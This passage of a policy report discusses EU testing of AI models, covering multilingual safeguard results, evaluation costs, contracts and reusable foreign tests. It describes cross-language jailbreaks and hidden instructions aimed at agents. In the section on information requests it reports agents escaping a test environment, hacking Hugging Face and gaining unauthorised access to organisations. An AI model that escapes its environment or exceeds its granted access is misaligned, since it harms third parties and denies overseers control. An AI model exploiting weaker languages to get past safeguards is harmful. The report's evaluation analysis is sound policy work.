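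The count of 22 configurations makes the pattern look more widespread than it is, because the same model at a different randomness setting counts as another configuration. Sixteen of the 22 were versions of Grok. OpenAI's models often followed the expected pattern and failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues used a form of item response theory, the method CAISI used to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. Their formula for the chance of a safe answer is

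P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. The term β is how hard the prompt is to refuse in English, γ is the added difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is any further difficulty specific to this prompt in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

A single failure rate per language combines all of these. When the researchers separated them, the prompts with large values of τ tended to concern physical harms, such as theft and weapons. Poor translation explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, though a few severe mistranslations produced extreme values.

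### The joint test by government institutes

The EU, Britain and the United States are among the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In December 2025 it changed its name from "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

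*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's joint test of safeguards in ten languages. Singapore led the test, and eight other members took part, including the EU, France and Britain but not the United States. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. They gave these prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which appear in the results only as Model A and Model B.

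Native speakers judged an average of 85.1 percent of Model A's answers acceptable, and 73.7 percent of Model B's. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, with acceptability near 50 percent in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. On privacy, acceptability was lower in English than in the best other language, by about 8 percentage points for Model A and about 14 for Model B.

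French was the only EU language in the test apart from English. Both models gave acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of the French prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property. On jailbreaks, their performance ranged from above 90 percent against one technique to 20 percent against another. The French results are reassuring about ordinary misuse, but French makes up more than 4 percent of the web pages in a common source of training data. Latvian and Maltese, which the test did not cover, have far less text.

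The institutes also compared the human annotators' verdicts with those of an automatic judge, another language model. The two disagreed in 18.9 percent of cases in Japanese and 8.3 percent in French. The judge often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In Farsi, it missed refusals that did not come at the start of the answer. Annotators noted that French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi answers tended to avoid a blunt no, which would seem impolite. A judge that looks for English-style refusals may therefore make a model seem less safe than it is, or miss a real failure.

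The exercise used a single run for its main results and few annotators per language, and its organisers treat the findings as indicative. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined which institutes designed the tests and which ran them in three joint exercises, including this one. They class the EU's AI Office as a body that ran tests others had designed. If the AI Office wants results in Slovenian or Maltese, it may have to help choose the languages as well as run the tests.

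### Whether models admit to being AI

AISI's *RealityTest* (2026) is a rare measurement of one model tendency across several languages. It covers three official EU languages (English, French and Spanish) as well as Mandarin and Hindi. AISI asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to a machine, and collected 3,152 typed or spoken questions. It then put the direct questions, such as "Are you an AI?", to 17 text models and 6 speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent.

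In text, models disclosed that they were AI about 45 percent of the time in Hindi, 44 percent in French, 31 percent in English and 30 percent in Mandarin. In speech, the rate was highest in French, at 45 percent, and lowest in Mandarin, at 14 percent. But models differed so much that the researchers do not consider the language differences robust. Language explained 1 to 3 percent of the variation in disclosure, while the choice of model explained 10 to 18 percent and the wording of the question 26 to 37 percent.

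For this behaviour, asking many different questions in one language would probably be more informative than translating one question into 24 languages. That may not hold for smaller languages, since all five languages in RealityTest have very many speakers. AISI also ran one of its most important checks only in English. When it told the best-performing models never to say they were AI, disclosure fell to between 3 and 27 percent, and nobody yet knows whether the instruction would reduce disclosure as much in French.

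Other tendencies can vary much more between languages. Testing Kimi K2 Thinking only in English would have missed most of the agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points that CAISI found when it tested the model in Chinese.

There is less evidence on false statements. The network's annotators found more invented or meaningless answers in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in languages with more training text. This gives reason to expect more falsehoods in the smaller EU languages, but the results don't measure falsehoods in those languages. On persuasion, Google DeepMind's comparison of Britain, America and India cannot separate the effect of language from the effects of politics and culture.

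### How large a European test would have to be

Suppose a tester gives a model 500 harmful prompts in English and the same 500 in another language.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 495 (99%) | 475 (95%) |
| Answered | 5 (1%) | 25 (5%) |
| 95% margin of error | ±0.9 points | ±1.9 points |

The model fails five times as often in the second language, even though the refusal rates look similar. The usual formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the refusal rate and n is the number of prompts. For English, this is 1.96 × √(0.99 × 0.01/500) ≈ 0.009.

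The difference of 4 points is too large to be due to chance. The ratio is much less certain, because it is based on only five English failures. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13, so the data don't support a claim as precise as "five times less safe".

Covering all 24 official languages would take 12,000 prompts per model. To reliably tell a 99 percent refusal rate from a 98 percent one, the tester would need about 2,300 prompts in each language, or about 55,000 in all. Even if every language were equally safe, 23 comparisons with English would produce about one false alarm on average at the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

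Collecting models' answers takes little money or time. Kanepajs and colleagues spent about $135 on 24,000 answers from five models, or roughly half a cent per answer. For RealityTest, AISI could collect 60,000 answers from one model in under an hour.

Checking the translations and the verdicts takes far more work. Kanepajs and colleagues checked 19 supposedly harmful prompts that models had accepted in Latvian and found that machine translation had made two of them harmless. In the joint test, the automatic judge had an error rate of 8.3 percent in French, and errors at that rate could by themselves create or hide the 4-point gap in the example. If two native speakers each spent two minutes on each of 12,000 answers, they would need 800 hours in total for a single model.

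Tests for weapons risks are harder still, because the reviewers must know both the language and the science. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, adds that every extra translator or translation service is another way for dangerous test questions to leak. It suggests full tests in priority languages, basic tests in others and a minimum safety standard for languages with little data. It recommends testing attempts to defeat safeguards in more languages, because an attacker can choose any language, including one that few customers use.

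### Which risks depend most on language

**Weapons and hacking.** A person who wants to make a pathogen or break into a network can work in English or use a translation program, so English tests of what a model can do should be a fair guide to the help available anywhere in Europe. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages, and a test in English may fail to elicit it. The Forum also wants uplift studies to compare the model with what people can find online in their own language. Someone who finds little in Slovenian may gain more from a model than an English speaker would, even if the model is worse in Slovenian than in English.

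The same reasoning does not hold for safeguards. If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Latvian, anyone can have the request translated into Latvian and the answer translated back. Against an attacker who can switch languages, safeguards therefore fail at least as often as they do in the language where they are weakest.

Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of harmful prompts in English and on 5 percent in each of the other 23 official languages. If failures in different languages were independent, the chance that a given prompt would succeed in at least one of the 24 would be

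1 − 0.99 × 0.95^23 ≈ 70%

In practice the same prompts tend to succeed in several languages, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it could not be below 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that the prompts with large language-specific gaps often concern physical harms such as weapons, which makes this more worrying, though their prompts were not about biological or nuclear weapons.

Krasnodębska and colleagues used classifiers that checked whether an answer was harmful, but not whether it would work. A model that is weak in Latvian may also get the chemistry wrong, so an unsafe answer may still be useless. Commercial products also have filters around the model, and the Frontier Model Forum says it remains unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the filters or both. Testers therefore have to examine the model and the finished product separately.

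AI agents add another route for attack, because the emails or web pages they read may contain hidden instructions in a language their filters handle badly. A company in Bratislava and one in London could both be exposed, whatever language their staff use.

A manipulation campaign aimed at Estonian voters has to persuade them in Estonian, so its author cannot avoid a model's weaknesses by switching to English. Clumsy grammar might make the model less convincing than it is in Britain, or it might do better than expected if Estonian readers encounter less fact-checking in their own language. Only a study with Estonian participants could settle this.

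The names, accents and stereotypes involved in discrimination differ from country to country, even where the language is the same. The Frontier Model Forum describes an exercise in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to get models to produce stereotypes in their regional languages and found over 1,000. European testers could use the same method. Translating an American hiring test into Polish would be easier, but a Polish regulator might be more concerned about how a model ranks applicants with Ukrainian names.

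## Who tests for the remaining risks in Europe

The AI Office has begun testing models itself, hiring contractors to test them, and relying on what companies and foreign institutes tell it. Most of its contracts and technical staff deal with the security risks that AISI and CAISI also study, and one contract covers the remaining risks.

### The Commission's six contracts

In spring 2025 the Commission announced a €9.08 million tender for outside help with AI safety, divided into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Four lots match the Code's specified risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A fifth covers "sociotechnical risks", the Commission's label for risks that arise from a model's interaction with people and institutions. The sixth pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing agents, and isn't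 tied to a particular risk.

By then the third draft of the Code had removed discrimination from the compulsory list. The contract notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, still lists sociotechnical risks with the other four as "specific systemic risks". As a purchasing document, it does not bind providers. But it ties the contracts to the AI Office's powers to evaluate and restrict models, which suggests that the Commission expected to investigate sociotechnical risks itself.

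The contractors on the five risk lots have similar tasks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could lead to harm and which thresholds should cause concern. They write new tests, which stay private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also produce a standard reporting template, brief the Office on new models and incidents, and carry out red-teaming or uplift studies on request. Because the tests are private, outsiders may see few of the results.

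The total does not show how much the Commission is spending on each risk, but an equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million, or roughly €500,000 a year over three years. That would pay for three or four specialists if each costs €150,000 with overheads. All six lots together would be about €3 million a year, around a third of CAISI's reported budget and about 4 percent of AISI's, although the AI Office also has its own staff. The division into lots is a rougher guide to priorities than spending would be, but still a fairly clear one, since CBRN has its own contract while discrimination, privacy and harm to democratic processes presumably share one.

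FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the CBRN group. It promises the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models over three years (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its main partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risk. Three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, add threat modelling, weapons expertise and engineering. FAR.AI also does red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

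SecureBio already had a contract with CAISI for biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). It will build existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and write new ones where there are gaps. SaferAI also has a second government client, Britain, which awarded it a contract worth about £63,500 in October 2025, according to Find a Tender, the official procurement site. American and British methods can therefore reach the Commission through shared contractors, without any agreement between governments. Sharing contractors saves time, but if the United States and the Commission both use the same flawed virology test, their matching results will wrongly look like independent confirmation.

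Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare the Code, leads the sociotechnical work. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) says the project began in January 2026 and will run to the end of 2028. The group will develop a way of modelling these risks, tools for identifying them and a technical compliance toolkit. It will also produce regular monitoring reports, and will carry out evaluations when the Office needs them.

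SecureBio starts with a finished test, but Technopolis has not announced one or listed the harms it will cover. If Technopolis needs most of the project to develop its evaluations, they may not be ready until after December 2027, when the duties on high-risk recruitment systems begin. Neither group seems to have published results for a named model yet.

### The AI Office's staff and advisers

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity" (quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a figure of 36 for July. Even if all 36 tested models, there would be fewer than two testers for each of the EU's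 24 official languages.

On cyber risks, the staff can also call on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model. The closest counterpart for rights is the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which has helped the AI Office draft a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect people's rights, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). From December 2027, certain organisations, such as public bodies, will have to complete this assessment before they deploy those systems. Each assessment covers one use of one system, so it will not show whether the underlying model has the same bias in all its uses.

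A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Office to systemic risks. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PIs Sahar & Maksym join EU AI Act* lists the members' fields, including capability evaluation, misuse, cyber offence, providers' cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power. The list does not mention discrimination, privacy or elections, although it includes "emergent systemic risks", which could cover them.

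The Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, only gives advice and does not test models, but rights advocates have a stronger voice there. In November 2026 it elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, one of the sharpest critics of the Code's third draft, as one of its two co-chairs. Members also discussed AI companions as a possible topic for their work.

The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If a recruitment firm noticed that a licensed model scored applicants with Turkish names lower, it could tell the Office directly. The Office would then have a reason to question a provider that had dropped discrimination from its list of systemic risks.

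### What the first requests asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that the office asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen described some of the requests' subjects to Euractiv. The office sent further requests after a series of incidents involving AI agents.

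| 2026 | Recipients | Reported subjects |
|---|---|---|
| August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Protection against theft of models, access for outside evaluators, use of outside safety advice, monitoring after release |
| August | More than 30 companies | Compliance with copyright rules |
| By mid-October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Agents that broke into outside organisations during the summer |
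| November | OpenAI and Anthropic | The number of incidents, effects in the EU, changes to safety practices, and reports that new models are harder to monitor |

The August rows rely mainly on Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission sent the safety questions to only some leading developers, because it was already in close contact with others. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and only then risks a fine for not answering.

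The AI Office sent the October requests after deciding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In one case, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and in the other, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

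So far the Office has asked about the risks on the security list and about copyright. Copyright has little to do with systemic risk, and none of the reported questions concerns discrimination, privacy or manipulation. But the questions about outside evaluators and monitoring could apply to any risk, and the detailed Article 55 questions may cover more than Virkkunen's summary.

The incidents explain much of this, since any regulator would ask about a break-in at Hugging Face before hiring bias. Politicians were also pressing for action on the same subject. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained after the hacks that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two other members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or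 removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers report about their computing power and test results. Their examples were cyber attacks and loss of control.

The preference for security seems to predate the summer's incidents. The tender was divided a year before them, and Virkkunen described the cybersecurity background of many of the staff before the Office's powers took effect.

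The Office may not have a clear case even in the area it has chosen. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which made it unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face incident, according to a New York Times report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. A case about discrimination by a model already on the market would avoid that problem, though the argument about specificity would remain.

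### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Commission can also address risks to rights through the Digital Services Act. It has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so the law's duty to assess systemic risks applies to it. CDT objected in 2025 that this duty covered only the largest platforms and search engines. The objection is weaker now that ChatGPT is covered, but it still applies to a model that reaches people mainly through other companies' recruitment or banking software.

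Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, sees the Digital Services Act as the main framework for ChatGPT's effects on fundamental rights, elections and minors, Uuk reports. But she says the AI Act is still necessary because the Digital Services Act does not regulate how developers build or train models. She wants the Commission's two enforcement teams to connect their assessments and share a risk matrix. Otherwise, one team could find that a chatbot misinforms voters while the other accepts a report on the chatbot's underlying model that omits elections.

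### Evaluators inside and outside the companies

The AI Office is considering "embedded evaluations", in which evaluators would presumably work inside a company. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on the idea. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has gone further by proposing to put EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories.

Evaluators working inside the company could examine an unreleased model, see the full test logs and ask why the staff chose one threshold over another. Martino Lena argues that access is necessary but not enough. Companies decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose those as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices so that the Office could compare them across providers. The decision to drop discrimination as a systemic risk would belong in that taxonomy.

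Embedding is expensive, and a unit of about 40 people cannot do it at every developer for every risk. Researchers from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, have described the general problem in a paper on proportionate evaluation. According to the European Commission's summary, some tests give better insight but need more time, data, computing power or access to sensitive systems. Gao and colleagues' hiring-bias test needs only ordinary access to a model. Embedded staff would be wasted on it, since only they could examine how a company monitors its internal agents.

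Providers will still choose the evaluators who do most of the outside testing. Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires them to use independent external evaluators with expertise in the relevant risk and experience testing models, with exceptions for safe models and for providers that search for qualified evaluators but find none. A provider whose search fails must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. Specialists in algorithmic bias may get little of this work, because a provider needs them only if it has identified discrimination as a systemic risk.

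In July 2026 the AI Office discussed a scoring system for evaluators with experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says an evaluator should have relevant expertise and be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. A government institute could probably meet that standard. But CAISI could be fully independent of OpenAI and still have a reason, because of its instructions on foreign regulation, to prefer a result that kept the AI Office from intervening. A score based only on the provider's influence would not account for this.

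### What Brussels can reuse

The Code can require signatories to consider foreign test results. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory compiling its list of possible systemic risks must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and other initiatives that the Office has endorsed for this purpose. The Code gives the international network of AI institutes as an example. If the Office endorsed the network, and the network found that several models leaked personal data in French, signatories would have to consider the finding, though they could still conclude that the risk was not systemic.

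The table is a judgement of how much published British and American work, including the network's joint tests, could help the AI Office with each risk.

| Risk | Usable as it stands | Usable after adaptation | Nothing to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Results on named open-weight models | Simulated networks, with active defenders added | |
| CBRN | Biology and chemistry tests of capability | Safeguard tests, in more languages | Radiological and nuclear tests |
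| Loss of control | | AISI's self-replication tasks, run on current models | |
| Harmful manipulation | | AISI's persuasion experiments, with European participants | Tests on high-stakes decision-makers |
| Discrimination | | British tests of career advice and CV ranking | Results on current frontier models |
| Privacy | | The network's test prompts | Tests for memorised personal data |
| Democratic processes, free expression and false content | | AISI's voter trials; CAISI's scoring of political content | Results on European elections |
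| Public mental health | | AISI's month-long trial of attachment | Results on commercial companions |
| Illegal content | | AISI's requests for help with crimes | Published tests on child sexual abuse material |
| Economic security, concentration of power, environment, non-human welfare | | | Model tests of any kind |

**Cyber offence** is the easiest case. A company in Vienna can download the same Kimi K3 that AISI and CAISI tested, so their result is as valid there as in London. For closed models, the Office would have to check whether the European product uses the version the institutes tested and which filters it has.

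The Office would often need confidential results as well. A private warning from AISI in London could help the Office decide which model to examine first. It would be weaker evidence for a fine or a recall, because the provider would presumably want to challenge the test method, which AISI may be keeping secret. The Office would then have to repeat the test with its own staff or contractors.

**CBRN** tests of what a model knows can also be reused easily in Europe, and SecureBio is already bringing one there. FAR.AI's contract also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, where the European work may eventually help Britain more than British work helps Europe.

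Testing for **loss of control** needs results on current models more than new methods. The latest models for which AISI has published self-replication scores are from 2025. If AISI shared its tasks, the contractors on the loss-of-control lot could run them on current models. The agent-testing software from the sixth lot should help, because these tasks require a model to use tools over many steps.

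**Harmful manipulation** takes far more adaptation, because each country would need its own version of AISI's experiments. Suppose the AI Office wanted to learn whether the British effect of roughly ten points holds in Romania, to within three points either way. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on the 100-point scale, each group needs about

2 × 25² × (1.96 / 3)² ≈ 530 people

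The persuaded group and the control group would together need about 1,070 people in each country. Testing one model in all 27 countries would therefore take nearly 29,000 people. Testing it in five contrasting countries would take about 5,300, which is much more realistic.

The EU can borrow hardly any foreign test results on **discrimination**, but the methods are cheap. Besides AISI's 2023 career-advice test, the most useful British contribution is a free toolkit for testing CV rankings from the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The EU would have to replace the names, jobs and qualifications for each country.

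Computing should be affordable for such a study. Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs of applications for each model, or about 48,000 answers. Kanepajs and colleagues paid about half a cent per answer. At that price, testing one model on the same number of pairs would cost about $270 per country and $7,300 for all 27. CVs are longer than the questions Kanepajs and colleagues used, but even at ten times the price, the total would be $73,000 per model, about 5 percent of an equal share of the tender. Most of the effort would go into choosing realistic applications and checking that the results did not depend on the wording.

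For **privacy**, the network's joint exercise offers a set of translated prompts and some French results, but the two models it tested are now old. Testers would also need to write their own tests for memorised personal data, using examples from each country.

For **democratic processes**, CAISI's test of Chinese models is a better starting point than its purpose suggests. A European version could score a model's answers against the programmes of every main party in a country and check whether the model favoured one. The AI Office would need to publish the questions or let the parties inspect them, because a secret government test of political opinions would be hard to trust. AISI's voter trials could then show whether a slanted model changed what people believed.

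AISI's attachment study would be a useful model for work on **mental health**, particularly if the Advisory Forum takes up AI companions. The EU would have to repeat the trial with products people already use, and any trial with teenagers would need strict ethical supervision.

The AI Office would first have to decide what to measure for concentration of power, economic security and environmental harm. Much of the evidence would come from company accounts, market shares and electricity use, which model tests cannot provide.
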